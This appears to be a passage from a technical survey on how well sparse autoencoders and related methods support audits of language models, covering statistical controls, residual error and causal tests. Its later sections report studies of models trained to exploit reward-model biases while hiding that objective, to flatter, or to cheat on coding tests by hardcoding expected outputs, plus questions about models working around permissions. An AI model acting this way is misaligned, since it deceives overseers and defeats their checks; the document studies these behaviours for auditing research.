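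Small differences between designs are even harder to establish. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. This matters less for an audit than for developing SAEs, but an auditor shouldn't choose between two similar dictionaries because one scored slightly higher in a single run.

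### False discoveries among thousands of latents

Even with a reliable score, an auditor who searches a large dictionary will find some latents that match a concept by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 1,640 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. The idea is to give every latent an artificial competitor, its knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but which the researcher creates without looking at the labels. The procedure has four steps:

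1. Record the latents on labelled texts and generate a knockoff for each latent.
2. Train one classifier on the latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute *W* = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the latent's weight in the classifier and β̃ is its knockoff's weight.
4. Select the latents with *W* above a threshold *t*.

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with a strongly negative *W* is therefore an estimate of how many latents have a strongly positive *W* by luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below a level *q*, the method uses the smallest *t* for which

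$$\frac{1+\#\{W\le -t\}}{\#\{W\ge t\}}\le q .$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

The method addresses a real gap, but the paper's conclusions are too strong. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, so it doesn't mean that at most 10 per cent of these particular 129 latents are false. It also depends on knockoffs that imitate the latents well. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE latents are often exactly zero and never negative. One of the selected latents was active on only 5 per cent of inputs, which a normal distribution describes poorly. The result also doesn't show that the other 75 per cent of the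 latents are noise, because a latent can fail the test when another one carries the same information or when the sample is too small. The test included only the most active 1.6 per cent of the dictionary, so it provides no evidence about rare latents.

The "real" in the title means that a latent helps predict the label given the other latents, not that the model uses it. Latents from a random SAE could pass the knockoff test too, since random projections of the activations also carry information about sentiment. Knockoffs protect against chance matches between latents and labels, but they don't replace a comparison with a random dictionary.

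### Which controls to report

An audit should report these controls next to the scores they qualify. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the controls with the same data and settings as the real SAE, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap for each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

| Control | What passing it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features, with realistic frequencies, correlations and hierarchy | The method can recover linear features under these conditions | Whether the real network meets the conditions |
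| A network whose task has a known state, such as chess | The method can find listed properties in learned activations | Whether it works for properties that nobody can list |
| Shuffled factors | The score depends on the directions of the factors | Whether the directions are correct |
| SAEs with random or frozen parts | Learning those parts improved the score | Whether the learned factors match the model's features |
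| The same SAE design on an untrained network | The finding depends on what the network learned | Whether the network uses it |
| Repeated evaluation with new seeds | The difference is larger than the noise in the score | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Knockoffs | The selected latents are mostly not lucky matches with the label | Whether the model uses them, and whether a random dictionary would do as well |

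A control for a claim about a single factor has to repeat the search that found the factor. If an auditor searched 16,000 latents for the one that best detects French, the control should be the best of 16,000 latents from a random SAE, chosen on the same texts and scored on new ones. One random latent, or the average of many, is not a fair comparison. If the trained latent detects French with 0.95 accuracy and the best random one reaches 0.93, the auditor should report both numbers.

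## Measuring what is left out and whether the model uses the factors

A latent can detect French better than any latent of a random SAE and still have no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses a factor, the auditor has to change the factor and run the later layers. The auditor also has to examine the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out, because the later layers receive it too.

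### High variance, little effect

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. Any method that fits a single factor by minimising squared error will choose one along the first unit, which explains 99 per cent of the variance but loses everything the output depends on. A factor along the second unit would preserve the output exactly, even though it explains only 1 per cent of the variance.

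In general, let *e* be the residual for an input *x*. As with small changes to the weights in NPEFF, a small residual changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of approximately

$$\tfrac12\,e^{\top}F(x)\,e ,$$

where *F*(*x*) is now the Fisher matrix for the activation. Squared error is *e*ᵀ*e*, so it treats the output as equally sensitive to every direction.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested how much this matters in a language model by training SAEs on GPT-2 small with three objectives, all with the usual sparsity penalty. The local SAE minimises the squared error of the activation. The end-to-end SAE instead passes its reconstruction through the rest of the model and minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions. The third SAE minimises that divergence plus the squared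 error at every later layer. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts from a baseline of 3.139.

| Objective | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needs about twice as many active latents to preserve the predictions equally well, so some of those latents must describe variation that matters little to the output.

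Braun and colleagues found a clear case at layer 10 when they mapped the factors in two dimensions, with similar factors close together. One region held 593 factors from the local SAE and only 2 from the SAE trained on the output and later layers. The 593 factors had no common theme, but they all pointed away from the first principal component of the activations. This component is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations that GPT-2 produces at the first token of a text.

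Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from a different text at all later tokens. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any other of the first 30 principal components. The SAE with only two factors in the region tracked the component closely only at the first token, where the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.996, compared with 0.262 at later tokens.

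The 593 factors are only about 2 per cent of the local SAE's active dictionary, and some have a clear meaning on their own, so they may carry other information as well. Counts from such maps also need care, because they can differ widely between regions that look similar. At layer 6, one region held 67 local factors and 3 from the other SAE, all of which seemed to make words that open a new sentence, such as "Moreover", more likely. A nearby region with apparently similar factors held 8 local factors and 19 from the other SAE. The comparison of active latents in the table is better evidence for the general pattern.

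Low explained variance can be equally misleading. At layer 10, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions for tokens after the first averaged 15 per cent of the original activations' length. A vector this short accounts for only 28 per cent of the activation's squared length, even if it points in exactly the right direction. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, so the short vectors did little harm to its predictions.

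An SAE trained to match the model's output can reach the right predictions through different intermediate computations. The activations at later layers differed much more from the originals with the end-to-end SAE than with the local one, and two end-to-end SAEs with different seeds learned quite different factors. Adding the later layers to the objective largely solved both problems. An auditor still needs evidence from another test, such as editing single factors, because a good match to the output isn't independent evidence for an SAE trained to produce that match.

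### What the residual contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the residual is partly predictable, so an auditor cannot dismiss it as random noise. They took 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted a linear map from each activation to its residual, using 150,000 activations. On 97,000 others, the map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the residual's squared length was more accurate, with an *R*² between 0.70 and 0.95.

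Features missing from the dictionary would explain why part of the residual can be predicted linearly from the activation. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs most features perfectly but lacks a few whose directions are perpendicular to all the rest. The residual is then the projection of the activation onto the missing directions. A projection is a linear map, so a linear prediction of the residual would have an *R*² of 1. Consistent with this explanation, the residual became less predictable as SAEs got wider and had more latents to represent missing features.

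The rest of the residual, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs got wider, provided the number of active latents was fixed. Wider SAEs reduced only the linear part. If that trend continues, adding latents will never bring the residual close to zero.

It is tempting to conclude that the nonlinear error consists of nonlinear features, such as the circles and curves described earlier. But an SAE can make a nonlinear error on a perfectly linear feature. Let a feature's strength *z* be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the SAE have exactly the right factor, with a sparsity penalty of 0.5. The coefficient is max(*z* − 0.5, 0), which leaves a residual of

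$$z-\max(z-0.5,\,0)=\min(z,\,0.5).$$

The best linear prediction of this residual from *z* has an *R*² of 0.80, so a fifth of the residual's variance is nonlinear error, even though the model stores nothing nonlinear.

The linear part of the error can also contain a curved feature. If the dictionary has no factors in the plane of the weekday circle, the residual includes the activation's projection onto that plane, which a linear map can predict exactly from the activation. So splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts does not separate straight features from curved ones.

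Engels and colleagues also compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error using one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, in which the two parts were about equal in size. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and a language model's descriptions of its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. These results suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE would eventually learn, though a gap of 5 points is small for two supposedly different kinds of error.

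The encoder does not seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and solved for better coefficients on each input, the unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error barely changed. The thresholding in the example above therefore probably doesn't explain most of this error. Wrong factor directions could still be a cause.

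Both parts affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, each recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. Braun and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues in which much of the measured causal effect passed through the SAE's residual rather than its latents. An auditor who traces a behaviour through the latents alone may therefore miss part of the explanation.

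Whether a residual seems unusually harmful depends on what the auditor compares it with. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE residuals harm predictions more than random changes of the same length. The difference disappeared in later experiments that compared the residuals with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. Models may be less sensitive to arbitrary directions than to directions in which their activations normally vary.

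Residuals are also larger on some inputs than on others, and a larger SAE tends to reconstruct badly the same tokens that a small one does. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide poor reconstruction on the inputs that matter to an audit. If a dictionary explains 90 per cent of the variance in general but only 60 per cent on texts in which the model misleads a user, the audit should report the 60 per cent figure with any claim about deception.

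### Replacing, removing and editing

Three interventions test whether the reconstruction contains what the model needs. Let *a* be an activation, *â* its reconstruction and *ā* the average activation for the task.

- **Replacement:** run the model with *â* instead of *a*. If it still performs the task, the reconstruction is sufficient.
- **Removal:** run the model with *ā* + (*a* − *â*), which deletes the reconstruction but keeps the residual. If this harms the model as much as using *ā* alone, the residual contributes nothing to the task.
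- **Editing:** exchange a few factors to change one fact in the activation, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

A dictionary can pass the replacement test but fail the removal test. Suppose an activation stores the name "Mary" along two directions, and later layers can read the name from either one. A dictionary that contains only the first direction passes the replacement test. But removing its reconstruction from the activation doesn't hurt the model's performance, because the residual still contains the second copy. An auditor who ran only the replacement test might wrongly conclude that deleting the factor would prevent the model from using the name.

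In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran all three tests in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved. Some heads detect which name is repeated and its position. Later heads, called name movers, avoid the repeated name and copy the other. An auditor therefore knows roughly what the activations in this circuit should contain.

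Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary from labels. Each prompt has three attributes, namely the name to be predicted, the repeated name and the order in which the two first appear. The factor for each value of an attribute is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average. An activation is then approximately

$$a\approx\bar a+u_{\text{name}}+u_{\text{repeated}}+u_{\text{order}} .$$

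Replacing a single factor, such as the one for "Mary" with the one for "Anna", should change that attribute without affecting the others. Makelov and colleagues compared the model's prediction after each swap with its prediction after inserting the real activation from the changed prompt. The two predictions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time for every attribute and part of the circuit. Three known attributes therefore capture most of the information the circuit uses, and a linear dictionary exists for them.

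They then tested SAEs trained either on prompts for this task or on general web text. For editing, they compared the original activation *a* with the activation *a*′ from the changed prompt. A greedy search looked for a set *R* of factors to remove and a set *A* to add, with at most *k* factors in total, that made

$$\Big\|a-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_iw_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_iw_i-a'\Big\|$$

as small as possible. Here α and β are the coefficients the SAE assigns to the two prompts. The search doesn't use any description of the factors, so an SAE can pass even if its factors make no sense to a person.

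The limit on *k* is essential because, with enough factors, an edit effectively replaces the old activation with the new one, which any dictionary with a good fit can do. Makelov and colleagues allowed the task-trained SAEs two, four or six factors. These SAEs could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the name to be predicted, although their edits were larger than those of the reference dictionary. For the repeated name, the test was mostly uninformative because the correct output often did not change. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more factors to have a noticeable effect, and some edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

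This test also distinguished learned factors from random ones. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task prompts with the factors frozen at their random starting directions, and these did much worse at editing than ordinary task-trained SAEs. On the general benchmarks in the previous section, random factors had often come close to trained ones. The limit on *k* is a likely reason for the difference. With random factors, a name is spread over many coefficients, so exchanging six of them changes only a small part of the name's representation.

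In the same experiment, however, SAEs trained on general text, the kind that auditors usually have, edited the circuit only about as well as the frozen random factors. The comparison is uneven, since the frozen SAEs had encoders trained on the task and the general ones did not. Makelov and colleagues also did little tuning. Still, an auditor can't assume that an SAE trained on general text will give control over a specific behaviour.

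Makelov and colleagues found another case, in one of the name-mover heads, where a feature's size did not match its importance. The head's query, which determines what it attends to, holds both the name to be predicted and the repeated name. Deleting either one changes the model's preference between them by about the same amount. Yet across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned many factors for individual names to be predicted and few for repeated names, whose average activations were slightly smaller. When the researchers shrank the contribution of the names to be predicted to the activations, the SAEs found more and more of the missing factors. An SAE can therefore miss a slightly weaker feature even when the model relies on it just as much.

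These tests depend on knowing the circuit. People chose the three attributes, and another set might describe the activations equally well. For most behaviours an auditor cares about, nobody has a reference dictionary of this quality. The auditor can still build one for a narrow version of the behaviour, such as prompts that differ only in the applicant's postcode, and test whether edits made with the general dictionary can match those made with the narrow one.

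### Factors that stay silent

A factor can also point in the right direction but never become active when its feature is present, because the direction comes from the decoder while activity depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examines this in a small network that stores 22 known features in 8 dimensions. Two TopK SAEs, each with 128 latents, were trained on the network's activations. One keeps 4 latents active and recovers the features well, while the other keeps 13 active and is deliberately poor.

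For each feature, Bal found the factor with the highest absolute cosine similarity, then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature. In the good SAE, all 22 features had a factor with a cosine of at least 0.90, but two of the matching latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active. In the poor SAE, 18 features met the same threshold, and three of their matching latents were never active.

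Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, with up to 77 per cent of recovered features silent. This comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE in which 17 of the 22 nearest matches never became active. Most of those matches were poor, since only about a tenth of the features in that SAE passed the 0.90 threshold. The later counts of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 are more reliable.

All five silent latents in the later run have the same cause. The network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, as Elhage's toy networks did, and the SAE learned one factor for each pair. Because latents can't be negative, each one activates for one feature in its pair but not the other. Bal compared directions without regard to sign, so the same factor counted as a match for both features. An auditor who compares signed directions would notice that the factor points the wrong way for the second feature. The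 silent latents are therefore partly a result of the matching rule, though many recovery scores use the same rule.

In a run on a different computer system, one more of the poor SAE's latents was silent, at a cosine of 0.924, because it narrowly missed being among the 13 largest. Tiny rounding differences were enough to change the result. Latents can also be silent because of absorption, as when a "starts with L" latent stays silent on "lion".

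A silent latent can't be used to detect its feature, but its direction may still be usable for steering the network. When Bal set one silent latent to a negative value, which the SAE itself would never do, the output for the missing feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Setting the latent to zero has no effect because it is already zero, so an auditor who tested only this might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

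The check for silent latents needs only the encoder and a set of inputs with the feature, so it should come before any removal test. On a real network, the auditor also has to estimate the feature's direction. Bal tried this with a public SAE for GPT-2 small and 83 concepts, each defined by eight sentences about the concept and eight others. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching factor, and one of the seven latents was silent. One factor was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. With so few sentences per concept, the estimated directions may share a component that has nothing to do with their subjects, so an auditor can't use these figures to estimate how common silent factors are in real models.

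### Factors chosen for their effect on the output

The end-to-end SAEs let the output influence the factors during training. One can also derive the factors directly from the output. For a word *t*, let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the word's score with respect to the activation. A small change δ in the activation then changes the score by about *g*ₜᵀδ. A direction with very little variance can still have a large effect on the score, so a method that starts from these gradients can find directions that minimizing squared error would miss.

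*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to Anthropic's Claude models. Sparse non-negative sums of its factors make up what the researchers call the J-space. The coefficients are constrained as in an ordinary SAE, but the factors come from the sensitivity of the model's output.

According to Anthropic, patterns in the J-space are smaller than the model's other representations but causally mediate its performance on the tasks studied. Once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls "higher-order cognitive functions".

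The researchers chose the factors for their effect on the output, so some effect is expected. A direction selected for making the word "France" more likely will probably do so. The answers about the capital and the currency are stronger evidence that the model uses the factors, because later layers must use "France" in further steps to produce them. A suitable control would change the rest of the activation by a similar amount and compare the results.

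The J-space also covers only part of what the model does. Anthropic reports that fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly do not depend on it. An auditor might search the J-space for a concept that the model is reasoning with, but failing to find the concept there would not show that the model doesn't use it. For instance, a biased association between a postcode and a credit decision might work more like the recall of a simple fact.

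### Decomposing the computation

All the decompositions so far describe activations at one point in the network, but they don't explain how one set of factors produces the next. Shi and colleagues distinguish two families of methods that address this: functional replacements, such as transcoders, and decompositions of the weights.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a block from its input instead of reconstructing the same activation. For an MLP block with input *x*, a simple version is

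$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b),\qquad \text{loss}=\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-Wh-c\|^2+\alpha\|h\|_1 .$$

The transcoder replaces the block's neurons with a larger number of latents, few of which are active on any given input. Each row of *A* determines what one latent responds to, and the corresponding column of *W* is the factor that latent writes to the output.

This makes connections between factors easier to read. Suppose an earlier factor *w*ⱼ enters the block with coefficient *z*ⱼ. It adds *z*ⱼ*a*ᵢᵀ*w*ⱼ to the input of latent *i*, where *a*ᵢ is the corresponding row of *A*. The number *a*ᵢᵀ*w*ⱼ is the same for every input, so the auditor can calculate it from the weights. With one SAE before the block and another after it, the original neurons still lie in between, and the effect of one factor on another can change from input to input. (Attention and the rescaling of activations complicate the calculation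 when the two factors are in different layers.)

The natural test of a transcoder is to put it in the block's place and run the model. Success supports a claim at level L4 but leaves open how the block itself worked. For two non-negative numbers *x* and *y*, for example,

$$\max(x,y)=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x).$$

The first formula has a unit that is active when *x* is larger, and the second has one that is active when *y* is larger. If the model uses the first and the transcoder learns the second, their outputs agree on every input, so no replacement test can reveal the difference. An auditor who reported the transcoder's unit as part of the model's mechanism would be wrong. The auditor could discover the error by intervening on the model's original neurons, because the model's unit is inactive whenever the transcoder's unit is active.

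Parameter decomposition avoids adding a second network. It splits the trained weights θ into components that sum to the whole, and looks for a split in which any one input needs only a few of them:

$$\theta=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C,\qquad f(x;\theta)\approx f\Big(x;\sum_{c\in S(x)}P_c\Big).$$

Here *f* is the network and *S*(*x*) is the small set of components required for input *x*. Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights, whereas NPEFF factorises a table of sensitivities. In the basic causal test, which follows from the definition, the auditor deletes the components outside *S*(*x*) and checks that the output stays the same, then deletes those inside it and checks that the output changes.

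Using the real weights does not make the split unique. Take a layer that copies its two inputs unchanged. Its weight matrix can be written in several ways, including

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

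If the inputs are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs one component per input and the second needs two. The reverse is true if the inputs are multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weights are the same in both cases, so the preferred split depends entirely on which inputs the auditor samples. Auditors therefore need to refit weight decompositions on different samples, just as they do for activations.

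## What factor decompositions have added to audits of language models

A decomposition can pass the tests in the previous sections and still do little to help an auditor find a problem in a model. Researchers have tested whether decompositions help by planting problems in language models and having auditors look for them. The auditors usually had other tools as well, such as the training data or unrestricted conversation with the model, so their success doesn't show what the decomposition contributed unless someone tried the same audit without it.

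### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and a language model can exploit them to raise its scores without giving better answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes training that began with synthetic documents about 52 biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or for numbers with unnecessary decimal places. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and to avoid revealing its objective when questioned. Marks and colleagues held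 five biases out of this later training to check that the model had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. The documents also described a bias against admitting flaws in the training process, so hiding the objective was itself a way to get high scores.

Three of the four teams discovered the objective, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. These three teams had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only prompt the model. This suggests that the extra access mattered, but it doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

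According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the SAE's training data included the synthetic documents, so the SAE was not independent of the model's training data either. An auditor can look up the latents that are active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the passages that activate each one most strongly. If a latent represents reward-model biases, these passages are likely to come from the synthetic documents about them. The SAE then works as an index to the training data. A text search could find the same documents, but only if the auditor thought to search for reward models.

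Prompting could also expose the objective. One technique gives the model plain text instead of a chat. The text might state that an assistant keeps putting chocolate in recipes, then break off before giving the cause. Marks and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of the completions revealed something about reward-model biases. If samples are independent, 20 of them have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of these. But the auditor must already have noticed the chocolate, and must recognise the right explanation among the wrong ones. Another technique, in which the model writes the user's next message, was revealing in only 1.2 per cent of samples.

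Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the hidden-objective model from Llama 3.3 70B. After adversarial training, both techniques failed almost completely on it. They then examined a public SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. Of the 20 latents most active on the assistant's marker, one was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population or urged the user to vote. This latent was also active on the synthetic documents.

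This is better evidence for SAEs than the original exercise, because the SAE did not depend on the planted data. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so a blind auditor would have learned very little from its usual description. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the latent would have helped an auditing team. Its link with the biases is also a correlation, and a causal test would have to show that the model exploits the biases less when researchers suppress the latent.

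### Replacing the human teams with agents

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A language-model agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can add or remove one tool and compare success rates. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools won the same hidden-objective game 13 per cent of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic describes interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data as key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

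Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to one country's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then used one of two kinds of adversarial training to discourage confessions, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name up to ten suspected behaviours per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

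With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, had the audited model continue them, and returned the results to the agent. Text completion without the second model gave no improvement, and the agent didn't use it at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

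The SAE tool recorded the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 general prompts, and a language model filtered out positions where the latents had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any type of model. It helped most on a model trained on documents to oppose AI regulation, where the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government had led the agent to ask about specific laws. Other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes in 16 runs.

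Chance could also account for part of the difference. If SAEs made no difference, nine successes would split this unevenly in their favour about once in 130 times, and the benchmark allows 56 such comparisons for the SAE tool alone. The agent's transcript makes a real effect plausible, but the comparison did not include a random SAE as a control. Descriptions from a random SAE could also have led the agent to a useful line of questions.

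Useful latents did not always lead the agent to a finding. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed closely related latents, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found it with other tools too. The low benefit from SAEs is therefore a result for this agent and this way of presenting the latents, and a more capable agent or an experienced human might make better use of them.

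### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find from activations. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word at the start of its turn, even in an unrelated conversation. An auditor can look for concepts that are active but absent from the text. This search seldom reveals ordinary mistakes, because their causes are usually in the prompt.

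Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models' responses to real users' prompts and to some agentic transcripts. For each one, an investigating agent edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The model had apparently inferred the range from the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

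These experiments provided a test with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by at most 15. In one condition, Claude could also query an SAE up to five times. Each query returned the 15 strongest latents, with descriptions, at up to 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tested two other tools that describe activations in words.

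None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models. Changing the predicting model, the prompts or the number of requests made no difference. The tools helped with some individual predictions, but cases where they left out the relevant fact or misled Claude offset these gains.

A likely reason is that the tools describe what is present but don't identify causes. In the example above, latents for ranges and random numbers may both be active, but Claude can see both subjects in the text, and neither latent shows that changing the names would correct the answer. Karvonen and colleagues searched the output of one of the other tools, which writes free-form descriptions of activations, for explicit statements that one thing caused another. They found such statements for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had changed a behaviour.

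The test covers only reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow changes to the prompt or the activations, because these could have revealed the answer. The result therefore counts against inferring a cause from a list of active latents, but not against causal tests on factors. That inference is a tempting shortcut when auditors have thousands of conversations to explain.

### Evidence in system cards

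This shortcut matters for system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. In a blog post on the same experiments, Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic often uses such tools for its system cards. Anthropic applied interpretability tools in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, or whether it was reasoning about the program that would grade its work.

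Some of these findings describe what the model supposedly believed, for instance that a way around its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it believed the workaround was illegitimate. Describing the belief therefore implies a causal claim, and active latents are limited evidence for that claim. Latents that are active after the event are also hard to interpret, because a model can represent that a past action was deceptive without having intended to deceive when it acted.

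Most of the case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, so readers can't tell whether the latents revealed anything new. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, because no other method gives evidence about some internal states. They also note that the behaviours in system cards are more sophisticated than most of those in their test, and may have clearer representations. But they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

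An SAE's contribution would be much easier to judge if the system card reported a test in which two analysts read the same transcript and only one also saw the SAE's latents. Before seeing the other's work, each would write down the most likely explanation and predict how the model would respond to an edited prompt. If only the analyst with the latents repeatedly predicts the response correctly, the SAE has provided something the transcript alone did not.

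### Concepts that the auditor already knows

An auditor often knows which concept to look for, such as deception or an applicant's postcode, and can write examples of it. The auditor can then use a supervised method, which learns from those examples, instead of an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the descriptions of latents in public SAEs, so each one already had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

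In the table, detection is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model graded how well the altered response expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three grades, each between 0 and 2, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

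| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering together. Prompting means asking a language model whether a concept is present, or telling it to include the concept.

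Most of the SAE's failure at detection came from choosing latents by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose a latent instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised methods. An auditor who searches an SAE by its descriptions may therefore miss a much better latent. However, word counts do about as well as the well-chosen latent without using the model at all. Many of the synthetic texts must have been easy to recognise from their vocabulary, so a high detection score here is weak evidence about the model's own features.

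Choosing a better latent for detection did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the linear probe, which had almost the best detection score but steered worse than either SAE method. In Shi and colleagues' levels, a direction can support a good L2 claim without being a good candidate for L5. The SAE's latents may still have effects despite their poor steering scores, because the benchmark measures useful control of a whole response. An auditor may need only a small, specific change in the output.

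Wu and colleagues caution that the automatic descriptions tend to cover individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which explains at least part of the poor result. The ranking for steering is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B with concepts from Stack Exchange forums.

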